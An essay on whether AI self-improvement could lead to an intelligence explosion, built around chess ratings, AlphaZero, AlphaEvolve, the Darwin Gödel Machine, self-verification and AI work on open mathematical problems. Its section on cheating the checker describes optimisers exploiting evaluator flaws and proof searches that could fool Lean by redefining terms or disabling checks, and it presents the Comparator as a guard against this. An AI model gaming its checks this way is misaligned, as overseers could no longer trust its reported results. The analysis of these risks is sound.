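Go is a more extreme example. *The Curve of Capability*, a forum essay that argues against a sudden explosion, reports that some Go programs in the 1990s gained nothing from faster processors because they relied on hand-written knowledge. Programmers then adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many continuations, and each doubling of processor speed began to add a roughly constant amount of playing strength, as in chess. The essay treats this constant gain as a general law, but the Go example seems to count against it, since one good idea raised the value of a doubling from zero.

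### Felten's argument from chess

In a post on Princeton CITP's blog, the computer scientist Ed Felten uses chess as evidence for his prediction of barely more than linear growth. He plotted the ratings of the best programs from the 1980s to 2017 and got nearly a straight line, rising about 50 points a year, while computer speed and algorithmic efficiency grew exponentially. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds a similarly regular rise between 1984 and 2018, with one jump in 2008 worth about four years of ordinary progress.

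Felten then supposes that designing machines is like playing chess, so exponential growth in a machine's intelligence brings only linear growth in its performance as a designer. If *I* is intelligence, its rate of growth d*I*/d*t* is proportional to the logarithm of *I*. Over a long time *T*, intelligence grows roughly as *T* log *T*, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

Suppose an AI improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. If it starts at 1,000 on some scale and initially improves by ten units a year, it will improve by twenty units a year when it reaches a million, because the logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand. Reaching a million would take about 54,000 years. If the rate were instead proportional to its intelligence, starting from the same ten units a year, it would take about 690 years.

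From his knowledge of complexity theory, Felten finds it "very plausible" that designing machines is like chess, though he doesn't claim to know it. He thinks those who disagree should explain why design would be different. That seems a fair reply to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

### Elo is a logarithm

The problem with the argument is that it measures progress in Elo ratings. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. If a program's Elo rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether progress in computer chess is better described as linear or exponential.

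If each doubling of computing adds 60 Elo points, it multiplies the odds by 10 to the power 60/400, which is about 1.41, almost exactly the square root of 2. The odds therefore grow as the square root of computing, so four times the computing gives twice the odds. If machine design is like chess in this respect, d*I*/d*t* is proportional to the square root of *I*, and intelligence grows roughly as the square of time.

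A player's strength could just as easily be measured by the odds of winning two games in a row rather than losing both, or of winning three in a row rather than losing all three. Felten's analogy gives a different result under each measure, even though every climb below starts at 1,000 and initially rises by ten units a year.

| Measure of chess strength | How it grows with computing | Time to reach a million if machine design grows likewise |
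|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | as the logarithm | about 54,000 years |
| Odds in one game | as the square root | about 6,100 years |
| Odds of two wins in a row | in proportion | about 690 years |
| Odds of three wins in a row | as the power 1.5 | about 190 years, and infinity after 200 |

The chess record fits all four of these different futures equally well, because "like chess" doesn't specify which measure of progress to use. The logarithm in Felten's equation came from the rating system. Chess is therefore evidence neither for the nearly linear growth he argues for nor for an intelligence explosion.

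Felten answered a version of this objection within days, in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that one can always turn a linear measure into an exponential one, but argued that Elo is the natural choice for chess because chess officials adopted it long before anyone argued about AI, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. This shows that Elo is convenient for ranking people, but his equation depends on how much faster a better machine would design its successor, which chess federations have had no reason to measure. When a reader objected that any numerical scale for intelligence is arbitrary, Felten replied that this was "arguably correct for chess".

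Some facts don't depend on the scale used to measure ability. If each doubling of computing adds 60 Elo points, a program needs about a hundred times as much computing to become a ten-to-one favourite over its former self, and another hundredfold increase to gain the same advantage over that improved version. Ord adds that if one measure of ability went to infinity by some date, its logarithm would too, so switching between them can't create or remove an explosion of that kind.

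The chess record is also limited as evidence about self-improvement, whichever scale one uses, because until 2017 the best programs didn't help to make better ones. Engineers supplied the faster chips and most of the new ideas, and a program that played better chess didn't help them develop either.

### How AlphaZero taught itself

In AlphaZero, playing strength did feed back into further improvement. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, described the program in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They gave it the rules of chess but no human games and no advice on strategy. It learned in a loop:

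1. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Its settings are random at first, so the early guesses are worthless.
2. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions and moves that it has seldom tried. The moves it ends up trying most are usually better than the network's first guess.
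3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules score the game as a win, a draw or a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the actual results and its move probabilities come closer to the choices that the simulations favoured.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

In effect, the network learns to predict immediately what previously took 800 simulations to work out, and the next simulations start from this better judgement. AlphaZero is therefore a real case of a machine acquiring, from practice alone, the kind of judgement that shortens a search. It did this by continually updating a single network, without testing whether each version was better. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, replaced its best network with a new one only if the new one won 55% of the games between them.

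AlphaZero overtook Stockfish 8 after four hours of training. The full run took nine hours and 44 million games. It was that quick partly because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. A single processor would have needed about five years to play the games, at just under four seconds each.

After training, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from judgement rather than speed. One reader of Felten's blog complained that Stockfish had to play without its tables of openings and endgames and spend exactly one minute on every move. Better conditions for Stockfish might well have narrowed the gap. Still, AlphaZero had gone from random moves to roughly the level of the world's best program in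 an afternoon, and along the way it had found for itself the twelve openings that people play most.

### Why the rise levelled off

AlphaZero's 64% score against Stockfish corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points, even though it had trained for more than twice as long as it needed to catch up. One reason is that perfect play sets an upper limit on chess ratings. Felten gives the example of a player who makes a mistake in half of its games. Against a perfect opponent, it would play evenly in the other half and score at least 25% overall, which puts it no more than about 200 points below perfection. He cites research by Ken Regan suggesting that perfect play would rate around 3600, and guesses that AlphaZero was near 3500.

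Most experts also think that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, no opponent, however intelligent, can beat a program that is good enough to hold the draw. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess. The same algorithm did much better at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess with few draws, where it scored 91% against the leading program, a lead of about 400 Elo points.

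Ord gives an example of how perfection can look like an explosion when measured on the wrong scale. As a system's mistakes disappear, the time between them rises to infinity, while the share of answers it gets right rises only to 100%. A chess program that never made a mistake would have an infinite score on the first measure, even though it could only play chess.

AlphaZero's design also limited how far it could improve. The self-play loop changed the network's weights but not its size, the number of simulations or the learning rule, which DeepMind's engineers had chosen. Informal evidence of what a fixed network can do comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. In *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480*, forum user Cscuile (2018) reported that a network of fixed size gained only 1 to 7 rating points per doubling of search once it was examining more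 than 400,000 positions a move, so more search added little beyond that point without a better network.

### Computer chess since 2017

Programmers soon combined the two approaches. Stockfish kept its fast search, but from version 12, in 2020, it used a small neural network to judge positions. It has continued to improve in small steps. Its developers reported a gain of up to 20 Elo points for version 17.1, released in 2025, over the previous version.

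Felten predicted in 2018 that ratings would probably flatten within a few years, and he was partly right. Programs still improve, and some rating lists now go above 3,800. These figures don't show that Regan's estimate of perfect play was too low, because different lists don't share a common zero point. Most games between the strongest programs now end in draws, and developers often start test games from deliberately unbalanced positions to get decisive results.

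### From games to AI research

MIRI draws the opposite conclusion from Felten. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human knowledge of Go after three days of self-play. MIRI argues that human civilization also taught itself, since no outsider taught people science. It therefore sees no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" couldn't overtake people at reasoning and research as AlphaGo Zero did at Go, and it challenges anyone who disagrees to identify the relevant difference.

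The argument is right that a machine can surpass a large stock of human knowledge. People spent centuries finding good ideas in chess and Go, and a machine found better ones in hours or days. Aske Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong, because a single design mastered chess, shogi and Go. However, DeepMind had to train a separate copy from scratch for each game.

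Self-play made AlphaZero better at chess, but chess skill is of no use for designing neural networks, so AlphaZero could never have produced its own successor. An AI that became better at AI research could, which makes AI research potentially more explosive than chess. MIRI itself says that the Go result involved nothing it would call a self-designing AI.

The other difference is how easily results can be checked, and it suggests slower progress in AI research than in chess. The rules of chess are complete and define exactly what counts as winning, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly and score the result without waiting for the outside world. Ord observes that much recent progress in AI has relied on training with answers that a program can verify, and that performance may level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing power.

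Even a perfect checker would be of limited use if each check took a lot of computing. AlphaZero learned from 44 million games, each of which used less than four seconds of one processor's time. If a single experiment in AI research occupied 1,000 processors for a day, DeepMind's 5,000 processors could run five at once, and 44 million experiments would take about 24,000 years. Researchers manage with far fewer because they have good judgement about which experiments to run. AlphaZero got its judgement from playing those games, but an AI researcher would have to get it some other way.

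## AlphaEvolve and self-trained language models: generating candidates and testing them

AlphaZero could learn from millions of games because the result of each one could be determined from the rules of chess with very little computation. Many computing tasks can also be scored automatically. For example, a computer can check whether a program sorts a list correctly and measure how long it takes. Researchers have used such tests to apply large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to open problems in engineering and mathematics. The model proposes many candidates, a test eliminates the failures, and the model builds on the rest. Some of these tasks are part of AI development, so progress on them, unlike progress at chess, can help improve AI itself.

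### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a coding agent, meaning an LLM connected to software that lets it write and run programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

1. A person supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that may change. The person also writes an evaluation function, which runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores.
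2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and gives them to an LLM together with their scores.
3. The LLM replies with an edit. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a slower, more capable one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The software applies the edit and runs the evaluation function. Easy tests come first, so a bad candidate fails before it has used much computing.
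5. The new version goes into the database with its scores. The database keeps a varied collection, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that a later one needs.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 4×4 grids takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and for 56 years nobody had one that took fewer, worked for ordinary or complex numbers, and could be nested to multiply larger grids. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48, for complex numbers. That is about 2% fewer than Strassen's, and the saving grows to about 10% when the method is nested five times to multiply 1,024×1,024 grids.

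A method for multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications is very hard to find, but routine algebra can confirm that it works. Nobody knows the smallest number of multiplications needed even for 3×3 matrices, where AlphaEvolve only matched the existing record of 23.

AlphaEvolve reached the 48-step method indirectly, by improving a standard search program that then found it. It made 15 changes to the program, such as adding random noise and penalising numbers that were not close to whole or half numbers. AlphaEvolve was therefore able to find rules that shorten a search when it had an easy way to tell whether they helped, even if such rules are rare, as sceptics argue.

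The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. Some improvements are tiny. On Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping sets, the best bound went from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Others are larger, such as a hexagon-packing record that fell from 4.000 to 3.942. Many of the earlier answers may already have been the best possible, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well the method could do on problems with more room for improvement.

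### Fewer candidates, longer tests

Google DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, worked in much the same way with smaller language models. It needed millions of candidates where AlphaEvolve needs thousands, and it gained nothing from larger models, while AlphaEvolve does better as its LLM improves. AlphaEvolve needs fewer candidates largely because it proposes better ones, though it also changes longer programs and receives more information about past attempts.

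Needing fewer candidates made slower tests practical. FunSearch could only handle problems where a test took at most 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate. Testing 3,000 candidates at 100 hours each takes 300,000 hours, slightly less than the 333,000 or so needed to test a million at 20 minutes each. Better judgement about which candidates to try therefore makes trial and error practical for problems where each test takes a lot of computing.

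The method doesn't depend on Google's own models. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks and did well with models anyone can download.

Somebody still has to write the evaluation function. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, reports that most of the mathematics experiments took hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints of their problems and the scoring rules that steered the system towards valid solutions. An estimate of the effort needed to check candidates should include the human work of developing the test, which can take months even if the test runs in a second.

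### What it did for Google's computers

Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own systems, and the company has published these figures:

| System | Gain |
|---|---|
| Scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres | recovers 0.7% of worldwide computing on average |
| A matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini | 23% faster |
| Total training time of Gemini, as a result | 1% shorter |
| FlashAttention, a routine used in many LLMs | up to 32.5% faster |
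| Writing of data in Spanner, Google's database (2026) | 20% less redundant writing |

AlphaEvolve improved the matrix-multiplication routine by finding a better way to divide one large multiplication into pieces that suit the chip. This improvement is unrelated to the 48-step method.

AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup of the routine shortened Gemini's training by only 1% because the routine takes up about a twentieth of the training time. Even if the routine took no time, training would be only about 5% shorter. A self-improving AI would face this problem everywhere, since a large improvement to one part of a system does little until the other parts improve too.

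The effect on engineers' time was bigger. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimising such routines from weeks of expert effort to days of automatic experiments. In *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, the company adds that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), a task that had previously taken people months. It also says that engineers now use AlphaEvolve regularly to design Google's next AI chips, and that one of the system's circuit designs went directly into the silicon.

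These gains can compound only if Gemini and AlphaEvolve each improve the other. AlphaEvolve does perform better with a better LLM, and it has shortened the training of the LLM it runs on. But its effect on training was very small in 2025. If every generation of Gemini cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take about 69 generations. Shorter training also doesn't make a model more capable unless Google uses the saved computing for something useful.

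Google DeepMind's review of 2026 lists many new applications but gives no second figure for the reduction in Gemini's training time, so outsiders can't tell whether the next round saved more than 1% or less. The published evidence fits a series of useful one-off savings at least as well as it fits compounding. All of these numbers come from the company that built the system, which presumably chose which successes to report.

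According to Google DeepMind, the payment company Klarna got a much larger gain, using AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google's engineers had probably already made most of the easy improvements to Gemini, and there are more left to find in a less optimized system.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team who now works for Anthropic, ran a small experiment in using AI to speed up AI training. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes how he built Nanochat, a chatbot about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, and spent some months reducing its training time from three hours to just over two. In March 2026 he gave the task to an AI agent called Autoresearch, which cut the time to 1 hour 48 minutes in two days and to 1 hour 39 minutes after five more, an 18% improvement on his own result.

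Autoresearch saved about six minutes a day at first and less than two afterwards, which is what we'd expect if it found the easy improvements first. Karpathy says that none of the changes was particularly novel, though he had missed them all. This is good evidence that machines can fix things that experts overlook, but we can't infer from a week of work on a tiny model what happens once those oversights have been fixed.

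### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves other programs, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible to find, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They count a change as good if the new version solves more programming tasks.

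The machine is a coding agent made of a language model and some Python code, which gives the model its tools and tells it how to go about a task. Only the Python code can change. A run starts with one simple agent and goes through 80 rounds:

1. The software chooses a parent from an archive of agents. It favours high scores and agents with few working descendants, but any agent with an imperfect score has some chance.
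2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and another 140 if it is among the best so far.
5. Every agent that can still edit code goes into the archive.

On SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real bugs in open-source software, the score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which consists of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing and replacing a few lines instead of a whole file. They also learned to try again after an empty answer, and to write several solutions and pick the best.

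#### Whether the improvements helped to make improvements

One control run bears directly on the intelligence explosion hypothesis. In it, the original agent made all the changes and never benefited from them. The control reached 39% on SWE-bench, and its gains tapered off quickly. Only about a third of its new agents could still edit code, compared with half of the full machine's. The full machine scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench, which suggests that better agents were better at improving agents. Agents' scores vary by chance from run to run, so a difference this size is limited evidence by itself, but Polyglot gave a similar result on a smaller set of tasks, with 38% for the full machine and 28% for the control.

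The archive mattered even more. A version that always built on its latest agent reached only 23%, because one bad change harmed every agent after it. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, so a rule of keeping only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

#### Cost, and where the run stopped

One run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, and about 41 of the 80 new agents reached that stage, for a total of roughly $14,000. So testing made up around two-thirds of the cost, not counting the longer tests of the best agents, even though software repair is one of the easiest kinds of work to check automatically.

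The run ended at 50%, just below the 51% scored on the same tasks by the best open-source agent that people had designed for the same language model. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have scored higher. The language model stayed fixed throughout, and they acknowledge that it limits what any surrounding code can achieve. When they put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the finished agent, its score rose to 59.5% with no further rounds. The original agent scored only 19% with that model, so the tools the agent had made for itself helped the newer model a lot.

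The tools helped more in some settings than in others. The best agent from the Polyglot run raised two newly substituted models' scores on Polyglot by little more than one percentage point each. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, which seems to overstate the result.

Later systems have removed some of the fixed parts. The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change its own rules for choosing parents or keeping agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can also be changed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. That is closer to what a self-improving system needs, since the agent in the archive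 that programs best may not produce the best descendants.

#### What is now known about the benchmark

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its standing. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. The news site The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The research group Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

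The audit weakens the Darwin Gödel Machine's results less than it weakens comparisons between companies' models. The first and last agents used the same language model, so anything it had memorized from training was available to both. Still, a loop that learns from its failures wastes effort if some of those failures were correct answers marked wrong, and this can happen even on a benchmark that, like this one, people have checked by hand.

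### Models that filter their own answers

Most questions have no automated tests for checking answers. A model can instead check its own work by writing many answers and training on the ones it rates highly. This works only if the model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this condition measurable.

Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the true score of answer *y* to question *x*, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let *J*(*f*) be the expected score of model *f*, averaged over questions and over the answers it gives. The model then rates its own answers and discards those below some threshold. If *f*′ stands for the distribution of the answers that remain, the generation-verification gap is

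gap(*f*) = *J*(*f*′) − *J*(*f*),

the expected score after filtering minus the expected score before.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers to a question and 40 are right. If it approves 30 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones, half of the approved answers are right, which is a gap of 10 percentage points over the original 40%. If it approves 20 right and 30 wrong answers, it has approved half of each group, so the share stays at 40% and the gap is zero. The gap is negative if the model approves wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Training on the approved answers can raise the model's accuracy to roughly the share of them that are right, so the gap is a good guide to how much one round of this training can add.

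Song and colleagues measured this gap for several families of models from 2023 and 2024, all far weaker than today's. On school mathematics, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly all methods of checking, even though they got some answers right. Among larger models, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used in training, at least with the better methods of checking. If that holds, each equal increase in this share requires multiplying the training computing by the same factor.

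Filtering made almost no difference on factual questions, because a model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed, for example, can't recognise the right date either. A model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and filtering changed this by less than a third of a percentage point.

Sudoku should be ideal for this method, because solving a general puzzle is NP-hard but checking a finished one is easy. On 4×4 puzzles, filtering its own answers raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%. A 7-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing, because it could not reliably do even the easy check.

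#### Why the gains stop

When Song and colleagues repeated the process, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, just as quickly in larger models as in smaller ones. The models became more likely to answer a question correctly on one attempt, but less likely to do so at least once in many attempts. They had apparently discarded rare correct answers that they failed to identify as correct, and assigned higher probability to some wrong ones.

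It isn't surprising that improvement stops early, because the process adds no outside information. A model that grades its own answers can only make them more consistent with the judgement it already has. AlphaZero also trained on its own output, but the rules of chess determined who won each game.

They also found that, with the checker held fixed, the gap shrank as the model producing the answers became more capable, because its remaining mistakes were harder to spot. A better checker widened the gap again. This makes recursive self-improvement harder, because an AI using this method has to keep improving its judgement of answers as well as the answers themselves.

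### Training on automatically checked rewards

A test from outside the model avoids this limit. In reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The program can check a mathematics problem by comparing the final answer with a known one, and can check code by running tests.

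Companies can also use AI to generate the practice problems. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that an AI can write many mathematics problems and keep the ones that pass a check, and later models can then train on them. Transformer says this method has been fairly effective so far in mathematics and coding. For other skills, companies build simulated workplaces, called environments, where a model takes actions and earns points for good results.

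#### Cheating the checker

A search for high scores can also find mistakes in the scoring. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), about later work with AlphaEvolve, compares the loop to natural selection, with programs selected by an evaluator that the user typically provides. A program that exploits a mistake in the evaluator therefore survives as easily as one that solves the problem. The evaluator in the matrix-multiplication experiment guarded against one such mistake by rounding every entry to a whole or half number, so that an almost correct method could not pass as exact.

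In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that suggested improvements had access to the benchmark's private tests, so it could have proposed writing the answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of this.

Cheating gets more serious as good ideas get rarer. Suppose one candidate in a million is a real improvement, and the checker always passes real improvements but also passes one bad candidate in a thousand. Out of a million candidates, it passes one good one and about a thousand bad ones. For half of the candidates it passes to be good, it could pass only one bad candidate in a million.

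Repeating the test helps if its errors are random, but a candidate that exploits a loophole will pass every time. Song and colleagues saw a mild version of this in knockout tournaments between a model's own answers. Later rounds generally added less than earlier ones, because more and more of the remaining answers were ones the judge had wrongly preferred. The harder good ideas are to find, the more accurate the checker has to be, and accurate checkers require more resources. People who object that good ideas are hard to find usually grant that checking is easy.

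#### The shortage of tasks that a machine can check

Whether this training could drive a rapid takeoff depends partly on how many useful skills a checker can test. In an interview with Transformer, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, was optimistic. He argues that AI research consists largely of code, which is easy to test, and that the experts who can design the tasks already work at the AI companies. He also expects AI systems to find a learning method that needs far less data, which must be possible because a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Davidson expects that "the market economy will find a way", and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

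Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, thinks the need for data will make the process take several years. Much of AI research is work other than coding, such as choosing promising experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters, and a lot of the knowledge involved has never been written down. Reed imagines every employee of the chip maker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating the job. He suspects that even then it would take months to collect enough material, the first attempt to train on it would fail, and researchers would have to find out how to use this new kind of data.

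Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which makes training environments for several leading AI companies, also reports a shortage. Some of the company's tasks train models to resist hidden malicious instructions. Designing them requires experts in attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. McIntyre says that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

Davidson's case seems good for work that a program can score within minutes or hours, which includes much of what AlphaEvolve and Autoresearch did. Reed's case is stronger for research judgement, where the result of a decision may take months to appear and depends on many other decisions. More money can pay for more attempts at once, but it can't make a six-month project produce results sooner. An AI might learn judgement from many short projects and apply it to long ones, as Davidson hopes, but nobody has yet tested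 this at the scale an intelligence explosion would need.

Tests also run on the same computers as an AI company's other work. Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Hindustan Times that AI companies must divide their computing capacity between paying customers, training new models and open-ended research. When customer demand rises, less capacity is left in the short term for experiments, however many ideas the models have generated.

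## Open mathematical problems and unpublished AI papers: two tests of machine research

A computer can check a mathematical proof if someone writes it out in enough detail, but no program can reliably tell whether a paper about AI has answered its research question. If easy checking lets machines improve quickly, they should do better at mathematics than at AI research. The evidence from 2026 fits this prediction. OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems within weeks. When researchers gave AI agents the questions from two unpublished AI papers, those who had written the papers rejected both results.

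### What a proof assistant checks

AlphaEvolve worked on problems where the answer is an object, such as a way of packing hexagons, that a short program can measure. Most open problems in mathematics instead require a proof of a general statement. These proofs can also be checked automatically if they are written in a formal language, using a program called a proof assistant. The best known is Lean. Ordinary proofs leave out steps that readers can fill in. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof reduces every line of the argument to steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. If Lean accepts all the steps, the stated theorem follows from the axioms, whether or not anyone trusts the author.

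Lean can't check whether the stated theorem is the one mathematicians had in mind. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) mention a problem in which Paul Erdős used the word "density" without specifying which kind. An AI agent disproved the claim for one kind and proved it for another, and it remains open for a third. Lean can accept both the proof and the disproof because they are about different statements.

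Lean also doesn't check whether an idea is new or who deserves the credit. In August 2026 OpenAI announced AI solutions to ten problems in mathematics and computer science, and said in its press release that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them.

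A machine that searches for accepted proofs may fool the checker, for example by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or by switching off part of the checking. Lean's developers wrote a program called Comparator to prevent this. It compares the theorem and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and then runs the whole proof through Lean's core again. Users still have to trust Comparator, the core and the person who wrote the trusted copy, but that is much less risky than trusting a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, where many of the tests were wrong.

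### Sixty-eight open Erdős problems

In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that AI companies announce their successes but not their failures, so outsiders can't work out the success rate. Outsiders often don't know the cost either, or how much the companies' own mathematicians helped. Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester designed FrontierMath Erdős to answer these complaints.

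Bloom runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, 652 of which were open in August 2026. He picked 68 conjectures from 65 of these problems that he considered especially interesting and difficult, each worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person settled it. An AI model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. It works without human help or internet access, but has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean.

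Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At a 3% success rate and $300 an attempt, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, which is cheap for a problem that specialists have worked on for decades.

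Astra could spend more than intended because OpenAI hadn't yet published its prices and the software charged it at roughly half the true rate. At the true rate, its failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. It also solved a third problem, but the solution didn't count because its cost, $405, was over the limit.

Erdős was working on that third problem in 1931, at the age of 18. It is about sets of numbers in which no two different groups have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also has this property, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of *n* such numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had got the largest number down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the largest number can be made smaller than any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, so the conjecture is false.

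#### What more attempts bought

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra many more attempts, often with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, including the first run, it solved five of the 68.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
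| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All these attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Spending about eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions, and the average cost per solved problem rose from $10,000 to $44,000. Some of the money was spent solving the same problems again, which exaggerates the rise. Still, Astra solved two problems every time it tried and had very little success with most of the others. Excluding the three problems it had solved in the first run, it succeeded in two of about 180 attempts.

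This is what we'd expect if good ideas are hard to find and repetition is a poor way of finding them. A better model made more difference. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks the benchmark, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29. Many of those solutions come from a single OpenAI release in early October, produced with an unreleased model that OpenAI considers significantly more capable than Astra. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI hasn't said how much it spent on each problem, and its model didn't have to write every proof in Lean. But it fits the earlier example of yes-or-no choices, in which better judgement extended the search much further than more trials did.

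### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered since the 1930s whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that they do. In OpenAI's solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that gets thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite.

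The group that found the solution had about 10,000 AI agents working at once, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them had worked the whole time, they would have done about a century of machine work. They wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. OpenAI's researchers told Science News that running the agents had cost millions of dollars (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*).

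People made several of the decisions that shaped the search. OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Its staff told some groups of agents to try to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to try to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents then solved an easier version without viscosity in about 50 hours, so the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. They also passed each group's best insights to the others. The 88 hours therefore reflect both a large machine search and the work of expert managers, who could see from the easier problem that this one was worth the money.

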